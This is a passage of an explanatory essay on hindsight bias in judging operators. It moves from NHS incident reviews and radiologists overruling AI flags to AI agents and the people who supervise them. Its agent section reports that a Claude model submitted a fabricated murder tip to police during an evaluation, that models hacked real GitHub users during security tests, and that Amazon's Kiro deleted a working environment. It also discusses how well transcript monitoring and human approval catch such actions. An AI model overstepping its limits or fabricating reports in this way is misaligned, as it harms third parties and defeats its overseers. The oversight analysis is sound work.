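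The framework also doesn't rely on blinding. The guide lists four methods, and none of them, as described, withholds the outcome from reviewers. One is the after action review, a group discussion that begins by comparing what people expected to happen with what happened. But NHS England also wants reviewers to study everyday work, meaning how staff do the job when nothing goes wrong, which could supply the missing comparison with uneventful shifts.

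Hospitals seem to make little use of the guides to everyday work. HSSIB, the national body that investigates patient safety in England, interviewed its own investigators and teachers for *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, released in October 2025. They had seen limited evidence of anyone using the guides. They said NHS staff liked the move away from blame but often applied the new tools superficially, and many investigators still relied on written statements because interviews took too long. By July 2025, 21,952 people had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 had finished it. HSSIB did not interview the hospitals' own staff, so the interviewees' account is second-hand, though they talk to hundreds of investigators.

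*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven investigation reports written under the old framework with seven written under the new one, all from one large mental health trust, and scored each from 0 to 2 on several criteria. The average score for avoiding blaming language rose from 0.86 to 1.57, and the average for avoiding counterfactual reasoning, usually marked by "should have", rose from 1.00 to 1.57. With so few reports, neither rise was statistically significant. The recommendations changed less than the language. Under both frameworks, the most common recommendation was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard. The share of recommendations that relied on administrative measures, such as training and procedures, was 82% under the old framework and 89% under the new one.

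The trust completed 28 investigations in a year under the old framework and seven under the new one. All seven new investigations concerned non-accidental deaths or homicides. The researchers drew seven of the old ones at random, of which four concerned deaths and the others included a medication error. The numbers are small and come from only one trust, but the new framework there seems to have concentrated full investigations on the worst outcomes, the opposite of what one might expect from a rule that plays down severity. Because the trust did fewer investigations, the required ones may have used up the capacity.

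HSSIB's staff said that coroners' expectations can also influence how a hospital responds to a death. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *Patient safety incident response framework preparing for inquests*, found nine coroners' reports on preventing future deaths that mentioned the framework. In one, from an inquest in March 2025, the coroner was not persuaded that investigations had improved. Hospitals are nevertheless adopting the principle of proportionate response. Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *Mortality Management Policy*, issued in June 2026, calls for proportionate responses to deaths "rather than default investigation".

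### What an accident investigator can still hide

The lead investigator of a fatal crash inevitably knows the outcome, because the deaths prompted the investigation. Someone also has to know what failed in order to decide where to look. But investigators ask specialists many narrow questions, and a specialist who judges one display or one decision often doesn't need to know how the event ended.

For flight 1951, investigators could have shown 737 pilots the captain's screen from the first minute of the descent and asked what, if anything, they would do. They would have had to ask before every 737 pilot had read about the crash, and to include screens from uneventful approaches. The answers would have tested whether pilots who didn't know about the crash saw "RETARD" as a warning.

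Some questions can't be answered without knowing the outcome, such as whether braking a second earlier would have saved a life. The lead investigator can also be biased in writing the questions and interpreting the answers, even if none of the specialists are biased. In the Philadelphia crash, an image analyst could have examined the photograph of the Ford's driver among pictures of other drivers and identified what was in her hand without knowing that two men had died. The NTSB would still have had to decide whether holding a phone meant she was complacent.

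## Radiologists judged after an AI system found what they missed

Radiologists leave a better record of what they saw than pilots or drivers do, because hospitals store the images. Years later, other radiologists can read the same image, either knowing where the tumour was or not knowing there was one. Comparing the two readings shows how much that knowledge changes what people see. A growing number of case files also contain the output of an AI system, which may have marked the spot the radiologist missed.

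### Cancers that are visible in retrospect

Harvey (1993), in *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast Carcinoma*, re-examined the earlier mammograms of 73 women whose breast cancer had shown up on a later one. Reviewers who did not know about the cancer saw signs of it in 30 women (41%). Reviewers who had the later mammogram for comparison saw signs in 25 more, for a total of 55 (75%). Most of the additional cancers appeared only as an asymmetric density, a patch of denser tissue with no match in the other breast. Harvey concluded that missing such a finding is not necessarily negligent.

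A larger American series gave a similar result. According to AuntMinnie's *Misses on mammo range from typical to nonspecific findings*, an expert compared 493 pairs of mammograms and judged that 286 of the cancers (58%) were visible on the earlier image. Five other radiologists then saw only the earlier images. In 111 cases (23% of the 493), a majority of them would have called the woman back for more tests.

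The method of review matters just as much for interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which the share missed through radiologists' error ranged from 4% to 40%, depending partly on the method of review. In the study's own review of 46 such cancers, radiologists who knew the diagnosis classed eight as clearly missed and 19 as showing nothing that warranted a recall. So reviewers who know the diagnosis don't always blame their colleagues, and the blind readings show that some misses are real.

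Lawyers and jurors usually see the image with the abnormality pointed out. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once lay jurors can see a lesion for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. Brady also quotes a Wisconsin appeals court that took the opposite view, holding that the question is whether the radiologist used reasonable skill and care, and that "errors in perception by radiologists viewing x-rays occur in the absence of negligence".

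### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI system affects this problem in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. They had 1,334 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Each participant read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met his duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each version.

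| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the share of people who sided against the radiologist was almost 17 percentage points higher when the AI had flagged the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed the bleed too, the share was only six points lower than with no AI, which could be chance. Considerably fewer people sided against the radiologist in this case when they heard the error rates. In the cancer case, the error rates made a difference of only six or seven points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people per version.

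In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn it makes mistakes. The brain bleed results fit this explanation. But part of the penalty may be deserved, because the radiologist in the flagged version overruled a warning that the radiologist in the version without AI never got.

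The error rate may have made jurors too lenient. If half of a system's flags are right, a flagged patient has a 50% chance of a brain bleed, and a doctor would need a very good reason to dismiss the flag. Yet jurors who heard this figure were no harsher than those who read about a case without AI. The experiment shows that verdicts depend on how reliable people believe the system is, but it can't show which verdict was correct. It also can't measure outcome bias, because the radiologist missed something real in every version. Earlier experiments tested for that bias by varying the ending.

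The same research group published a follow-up in March 2026, using the brain bleed case and 282 new participants. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, he read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. He found no bleed in either version. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought he had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice. The extra reading is some evidence of care, but it came before he saw the flag, so it is little evidence of how carefully he considered the warning.

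Professionals may judge in a similar way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and Germany about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The most useful comparison is between two physicians who gave the same nonstandard dose, one on the AI's advice and one against it. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, American lay people rated the physician who followed the AI 5.16 and the one who overruled it 4.74. The 248 German physicians in the study rated them about 6.1 and 5.3. German lay people's ratings did not differ significantly. The case involved choosing a treatment rather than reading an image, but the results suggest that replacing jurors with medical experts would not remove the penalty for contradicting an AI.

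### Why most flags are false

After the death in Tempe, police had to run a road test to find out what a careful driver could have seen. Such a test seems unnecessary when an AI system has marked an abnormality that a radiologist missed, because the system did detect it.

An AI mark on an earlier mammogram shows only what the software could detect. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, studied Norwegian women whose mammograms had received high AI risk scores both two and four years before their cancer was found. Four years before diagnosis, one system had marked the place where the cancer later appeared in 26 of 43 cases. Two radiologists who knew that location still rated 23 of those 26 mammograms as negative or as showing only nonspecific signs. A second system gave nearly the same result.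 If specialists can't see anything suspicious even when they know where to look, the AI's success isn't evidence that the original radiologist was careless.

An AI system can also correctly flag a patient but fail to mark the cancer's location. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), pairs of British readers settled disagreements between a radiologist and an AI. They overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it within about three years. The cancer's location was known in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of those the AI had not marked it. A lawyer could truthfully say that the AI had flagged each of those 36 women, but a radiologist who checked the areas it marked would have found no cancer there.

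The jury also doesn't see the flags that the radiologist was right to dismiss. Suppose that one scan in 200 shows a cancer, that the AI flags 90% of cancers, and that it also flags 10% of scans without one. Over 20,000 scans, the result is:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,990 | 2,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 17,910 | 17,920 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

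Only 90 of the 2,080 flags are correct, or about one in 23. The rest are false because healthy patients are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the cancers do. A plaintiff's lawyer can tell the jury that the AI catches 90% of cancers, and the defence can reply that 96% of its flags are wrong. Both statements are true, but jurors who hear only the first may think the radiologist ignored a near certainty.

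The performance of real systems depends on the threshold that a hospital chooses. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) report in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a second Norwegian study, that just under 90% of the mammograms in the top 5% of AI scores did not show cancer. In the British study, the published rates imply that the readers who settled disagreements rejected about 3,900 mistaken recalls and about 117 that involved a real cancer. About 97% of their decisions to overrule were therefore right, though some of these recalls had come from the first human reader instead of the AI.

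### When dismissing a flag is careless

A flag can be useful even if it is usually false. In the invented example, a flagged scan has a 4.3% chance of showing cancer, compared with about 0.06% for an unflagged scan, so flagged patients are almost 80 times as likely to have the disease. A 4.3% chance is too low to justify surgery but high enough to justify another look.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used in German screening centres. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without help. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious and the AI strongly disagrees, an alert marks the suspected area, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose alerts they accepted turned out to have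 breast cancer. At least 9% of the alerts were therefore correct, compared with a cancer rate of 0.6% among all the women screened with AI support. A radiologist who rejected every alert unread would have ignored these correct warnings, although a colleague reading the same images might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway.

A reviewer can't easily tell careless dismissals from careful ones, because both are usually right. If one radiologist closed all 2,080 flags without looking, she would be right 1,990 times, or 96% of the time. If another looked again at every flag and dismissed 1,800 of the false ones and, despite his care, 20 of the real cancers, 99% of his dismissals would be right. Over a few dozen flags, their results could look identical.

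A single missed cancer is weak evidence that the radiologist was careless, just as an accident alone is weak evidence that an operator was. If one in ten radiologists is careless, and a careless one dismisses 90 flagged cancers for every 20 that a careful one dismisses, then nine careful radiologists together dismiss 180 for every 90 that the careless one does. Two thirds of the dismissed cancers that reach a courtroom would then involve a careful radiologist.

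Punishing every wrong dismissal would also harm patients. Grayson Baird, who worked on the juror studies, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests. In the example, a radiologist who never dismissed a flag would call back 1,990 healthy people to find 90 cancers.

### What to record when dismissing a flag

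In a hypothetical case, two radiologists dismiss the same AI flag on the same mammogram, and the woman is diagnosed with cancer a year later. The diagnosis can't show whether either radiologist dismissed the flag carefully, but a record made before anyone knew the outcome often can. Some hospitals already keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a review of the pressures on the profession. If a hospital stores the flag but not the radiologist's response, a later reader learns only that the radiologist had a warning.

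| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flag | Records that nothing looks suspicious | Records nothing |
| What the AI displayed | A cluster of calcifications in the left breast | The same |
| After the flag | Enlarges the marked area and opens the previous mammogram, taking 80 seconds | Closes the alert after two seconds |
| Reason given | "Calcifications unchanged since 2024" | "Not significant" |
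| Last 100 flags | Looked again at 97 and recalled 12 patients | Closed 95 within three seconds and recalled one patient |

The first radiologist may have been wrong, but he looked again and gave a sensible kind of reason, which someone else can check against the 2024 image. In the second Norwegian study, calcifications alone accounted for about 70% of the AI's false flags. Reviewers who could compare the falsely flagged images with earlier mammograms scored 93% of them as negative, while reviewers without earlier mammograms scored 58% of a similar set as negative. The reviewers knew that none of these women had cancer, which may have made them readier to dismiss the marks, but they knew this for both sets.

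The two seconds count against the second radiologist, but they aren't conclusive, since some false marks are obvious at a glance. Her last 100 flags are better evidence. Most of those patients were presumably healthy, so the pattern would be just as visible and open to criticism if this patient had been healthy too. A hospital that checked such logs regularly could correct the habit before it did any harm.

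The record needs to include the AI's version, its threshold and the exact area it marked, because a later version may flag things that the one in use did not. Running a 2026 system on a 2023 scan shows what 2026 software can detect, but the radiologist in 2023 never had that warning. The entries also have to be quick to make. In the German study, the median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that set off an alert, compared with 30 seconds for those the AI left unclassified. If radiologists have to write a paragraph about each of 2,080 flags, they will probably paste in the same one each time, and the record will no longer show who looked at the marked area.

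A reviewer can use the log and the stored image to answer most of the four questions separately. The image shows whether a signal was present. The reviewer can test whether a radiologist could have perceived it by mixing the image with other flagged scans and giving them to radiologists who don't know the outcomes. The log shows whether this radiologist checked. The fourth question, whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped, is medical, and the answer may be no even when the dismissal was careless.

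## AI agents and their human supervisors, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, for example by opening web pages, filling in forms or running commands on a server. People supervise agents by approving actions before they happen or by reading the logs afterwards. A radiologist can look again at a single flagged image, but an agent's supervisor may have to approve hundreds of actions a day or find one bad action among millions in the logs.

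### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was running a test in which the model invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and performed them. One of the pages had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description.

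The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic disclosed the tip two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which its models had misused real websites. It blamed no individual. It attributed most of the cases to what it calls "persistence", a model's tendency to work around an obstacle instead of stopping. In the Philadelphia case, it also cited its own instructions, which prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything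 or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

That gap is easy to see now, and part of it was easy to see in July. Web forms are common, so anyone who sends a model to random pages can expect it to find some. A form for murder tips was much harder to predict. One could also argue that a false murder tip is destructive, and that the model therefore broke the instructions it had.

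Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times because a model does it a little differently each time, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's report on unintended behaviour during Claude evaluations. Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing the transcripts, or logs, of these runs, starting in July. It first reviewed cybersecurity tests that should have been offline, then tests with intentional internet access, and then less serious behaviour.

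Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The scan found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the search picked out. A person reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 240 days a year, would need about 80 years to read them all.

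The transcript in the Philadelphia case contained a signal that any reader would have understood, because the model had written out the tip. It is much less clear that a reasonable rate of checking would have caught it. Reading a random 1% of the runs would have left a 99% chance of missing this one. A search for forms submitted to government websites would have worked better, but only if someone had thought to run it. Only an approval step or a block on submissions could have stopped the tip, since the model had already sent it by the time anyone could have read the full transcript. But finding it quickly would have let Anthropic warn the police before a detective spent time on it.

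The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it then took to report it. How long the tip took to find depends on how many transcripts there were and what people were looking for. Hindsight hardly distorts a judgement about the reporting time, because by then people at Anthropic already knew about the tip. To say how much of the delay was unacceptable, a reviewer needs the date on which someone at Anthropic first saw the tip.

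Anthropic described the real-world impact of its cases as "minimal", which is a statement about outcomes. If the site had not marked the tip as spam, a detective might have followed it up and raised a grieving family's hopes. The instructions and the monitoring would have been the same, so the spam label is no reason to judge them more favourably. Anthropic responded more strictly than the outcome alone would suggest, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

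### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services customers what they are spending, stopped working in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, which had deleted the environment it was working on. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention" and called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

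Amazon replied publicly the next day, confirming the interruption but attributing it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual work, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon had told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if that incident was internal.

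It is unclear which user the phrase "user error" refers to. The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", but someone else may have set those permissions, perhaps long before the incident. If the engineer did not know how much Kiro could delete, the gap in knowledge was similar to that of the Asiana trainee, who did not know when his autothrottle would stop controlling the speed.

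The AI may have made the outage more likely, even though Amazon is right that permission to delete something is dangerous whoever has it. An engineer working without the AI might not have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that is informative only if the company had compared the number of mistakes per change with and without the tools.

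By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it takes any action, and the four questions can't be answered without knowing whether it asked before the deletion and what the request said. If the engineer or a colleague had set Kiro to act without asking, there was no signal to notice when it deleted the environment, and a reviewer should look at the decision to let it do so. If Kiro displayed a request to delete the environment and the engineer approved it, the signal was plain and the engineer could have stopped the deletion with one click. Kiro may also have displayed a vague request, such as one to "apply changes", which the engineer could see but not properly understand. Amazon did not mention a request in its reply.

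The employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable" after they happened, so that claim needs the same scrutiny as "user error". An email from November warning that Kiro had too much access would support it. Without such evidence, the outages could have altered the employee's honest memory of how foreseeable they seemed beforehand.

Amazon's remedies addressed more than the cause it had identified. It introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. Peer review guards against a mistake by any single engineer, with or without AI. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked adoption closely. A review of the engineer's conduct should consider that target, because an employer that wants people to use a tool more has weak grounds to fault them for relying on it.

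Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, describes a briefing note for a March 2026 meeting about a separate series of outages at Amazon's retail business. The note listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents had involved AI, that AI had not caused it, and that the company's systems had allowed an engineering team's "user error" to have a broader impact than it should have. The deletion might have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing detail. To find out which, a reviewer would need to compare the drafts and ask who changed them and on what evidence.

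### Replaying an incident

In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions by two models, all connected with a few behaviours. Counting actions gives a much larger total than counting behaviours, so incident totals from different organisations are hard to compare. The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. Investigators need a copy of such material before anyone removes it.

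Because an agent is software, investigators can replay its task many times with one thing changed. Accident investigators can rarely test so directly whether a different action would have prevented an accident. Anthropic suggested that instructions with clearer limits might have prevented some of its own cases of a model overstepping. It could test this by replaying the tasks offline with such instructions and counting how often the model still oversteps.

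A replay reproduces only the AI agent's behavior. Its supervisors now know what happened, so testing what they could have noticed requires people who don't know the outcome.

### How many misses a design produces

Suppose a company has 50 reviewers who each approve or reject 400 agent actions a day. One action in 2,000 is harmful, and the reviewers catch 80% of those. Of the 20,000 actions they review each day, 10 are harmful. They reject eight and approve two.

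Before it hired anyone, the company could have calculated that human review would miss two harmful actions a day, using the number of actions, the share that are harmful and the catch rate. Anyone who investigates one of those two approvals will find a person who looked at a harmful action and let it through, which may well look like carelessness.

Over 20 working days, each reviewer misses 0.8 harmful actions on average. If all 50 reviewers are equally careful, chance alone will leave about 22 of them with no misses that month and nine or ten with two or more. A manager who disciplines those nine or ten will be punishing them for bad luck, and the reviewers with two or more misses the next month will mostly be different people.

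Each reviewer has 72 seconds per action, assuming an eight-hour day without a break. If a proper check takes five minutes, the company needs about 208 reviewers instead of 50. An 80% catch rate may also be too high, since people watching road scenes missed more than half of the hazards when hazards were rare. Harmful actions are even rarer in this example, though approving actions is a different task from watching a road.

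A second approver adds little unless the two people check independently. If a colleague reviews everything the first reviewer has approved and also catches 80% of the remaining harmful actions, the misses fall from two a day to 0.4. If the colleague assumes the first reviewer was careful and catches only 20%, they fall to 1.6. Amazon's plan to have senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes faces this problem. The plan also takes up senior engineers' time, and the more changes they have to sign off, the less time they have for each one.

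The company could instead let software approve the 18,000 safest-looking actions. Each reviewer would then check 40 actions a day, with 12 minutes for each. If the software wrongly approves one of the ten harmful actions and the reviewers catch 90% of the other nine, 1.9 harmful actions a day would still get through, hardly better than before. But about half of those would never have reached a person, so nobody could blame a reviewer for them. It may do more good to make mistakes reversible, for example by holding deleted files for a week, so that a reviewer who notices late can still act.

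Reviewers may still differ in how careful they are. A company can measure this without waiting for an accident by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous actions into the queue. If one reviewer stops about 80 of 100 such tests and another stops about 40, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The tests probably keep reviewers more alert than usual, because they make actions that look dangerous more common. They are therefore better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many real dangers the team misses.

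### Proposals for analysing AI incidents

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed hospital patients in the 1980s. Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and software, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. They say investigators should generally assume that operators acted in good faith and made the best judgements they could with the information they had. They also object to safety methods that make operators and users responsible for controlling risk. They want companies to have senior staff dedicated to safety, examine near misses critically and keep records of who was responsible for what.

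This is good advice for the start of an investigation, but it would be too generous as a conclusion, since an operator who streams a television show at the wheel is not making the best judgement she can. Kroll and colleagues' account of past disasters also has a hindsight problem. They write that the hazards were well known beforehand, but in a large organisation somebody has usually warned about something, and after a disaster people remember the warning that matched it. They also find the preconditions of disaster, such as constant rush work and a culture of "no bad news", throughout the technology industry. Like the tight budgets and staff shortages in HFACS reviews, problems this common prove little about the cause of a particular accident.

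*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, sorts the causes of an incident into the system itself, the context the agent worked in and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, system documentation, access to the system and details of the tools the agent could use. To judge a supervisor, they would also need to know what was on the supervisor's screen.

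Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus instead on the person overseeing the system and argue that this person can be effective only under four conditions. The examples in the table apply these conditions to a person who approves an agent's actions.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A rejection that really stops the action | A stop button that does not work, or an action that has already run |
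| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know how to respond | A request that hides a deletion behind "apply changes" |
| Self-control | The ability to keep paying attention and carry out a decision | A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to prevent harm | Approving everything in order to go home early |

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) is morally responsible. A reviewer who meets all three but doesn't care about the outcome is therefore both ineffective and to blame. If the screen hid the deletion, the reviewer is still ineffective but not to blame. A company that wants effective supervisors has to give them the same things that would make it fair to hold them responsible.

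The conditions still require judgement because each is a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues require only "sufficient" knowledge, and a reviewer who knows what the agent deleted may easily decide that the screen gave enough information. Whether a normal person's mind would wander should also be tested on normal people, preferably before an incident.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these conditions for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight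 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these safeguards, for the reason Dekker gave against telling pilots to stare harder. An employer might even use it against the supervisor, by showing an investigator the slide on automation bias from her training course and arguing that she had been warned. But the Act places these duties on the provider and the employer, and the slide doesn't prove that she had the time or authority to act on the warning.

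Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. A provider must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident is a widespread breach or disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

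These rules would probably not have covered the false tip or the Cost Explorer interruption, even if both had happened in Europe, because neither system was clearly high-risk under the Act and neither outcome was serious enough. Whether a failure is formally investigated depends on its severity, as it did under the old rules in English hospitals, so the authorities will learn little about identical failures that did no harm. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the oversight requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

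### A sequence for reviewing a missed AI failure

Suppose an agent maintains the databases of an online shop. At 4:10 p.m. it asks for permission to "clean up 14 unused tables", and a reviewer approves. One of the tables contained customers' orders. She had already handled 310 requests that day, and all 60 earlier requests of this kind had been harmless. An investigation could go through five steps, in this order:

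1. **Preserve the evidence.** Before anyone repairs or updates the system, copy the agent's log, the model version, its settings and permissions, and the approval screen exactly as the reviewer saw it, including anything she would have had to scroll to. Keep every draft of the incident report as well.
2. **Reconstruct her afternoon.** Set out what she could see and reasonably expect at each request, as Dekker did for flight 1951, and include the 60 harmless clean-ups.
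3. **Test the request on fresh reviewers.** Give 20 people who do the same job a queue of 100 requests that includes this one, at the same pace and without telling them what happened. Count how many approve it.
4. **Examine workload and authority.** Find out how many requests she had to handle, what happened to colleagues who worked slowly or rejected a lot, and whether she could stop the agent without asking a manager.
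5. **Judge her conduct.** Have someone who has not heard about the lost orders assess how she checked requests that day, and bring in the damage only afterwards.

The third step limits hindsight the most. If 13 of the 20 approve the request, the true share among such reviewers is plausibly anywhere from about 41% to 85%. That range is too wide to establish whether most of them would have approved it, but the result refutes the claim that anyone paying attention would have noticed the problem. If only two approve it, the problem was probably recognisable and her approval needs another explanation. The test will probably make the screen look better than it is, because people who know they are being tested pay more attention than people at the end of a working day.

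The same test can check a remedy. Another 20 people could get a request that reads "delete 14 tables, one of them last used today". If approvals fall from 13 to 3, the wording explains much of why the reviewer missed the problem, and changing it will help more than retraining the reviewer.

At 72 seconds per request, 100 requests take two hours, so each group of 20 people takes 40 working hours, which is too much for every small mistake. A company could reserve the full test for types of request that keep causing trouble, including those where someone caught the problem just in time, and use a handful of colleagues for the rest. It should choose cases by what it can learn from them, or it will again study only the misses that did damage.

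The investigator examines workload before conduct in this sequence because workload determines how often the reviewer could reasonably have checked. If she had 72 seconds per request and opening the list of tables took three minutes, she could not have opened it every time. The investigator then has to decide which requests deserved the extra time, using only what was on the screen.

Individual fault can still be the right finding. Suppose the company's rules required reviewers to open the list before approving any deletion, its schedule left time for this, and the reviewer's colleagues did so 95% of the time. Suppose also that, according to the log, she never opened it that week and approved her last 90 requests in three minutes. She had the information, the time and the power to stop the agent, and she broke a rule she knew. Her conduct would be just as wrong if all 14 tables had been empty.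 The company would still be responsible for fixing any problems with its screen.

The finding is also right when someone switches off the approval step without permission or falsifies a log. It can also apply to people who never saw the request. If a manager had calculated that the team would miss two harmful actions a day but assured customers that a human caught every one, he would be at fault even if no agent had deleted anything yet.
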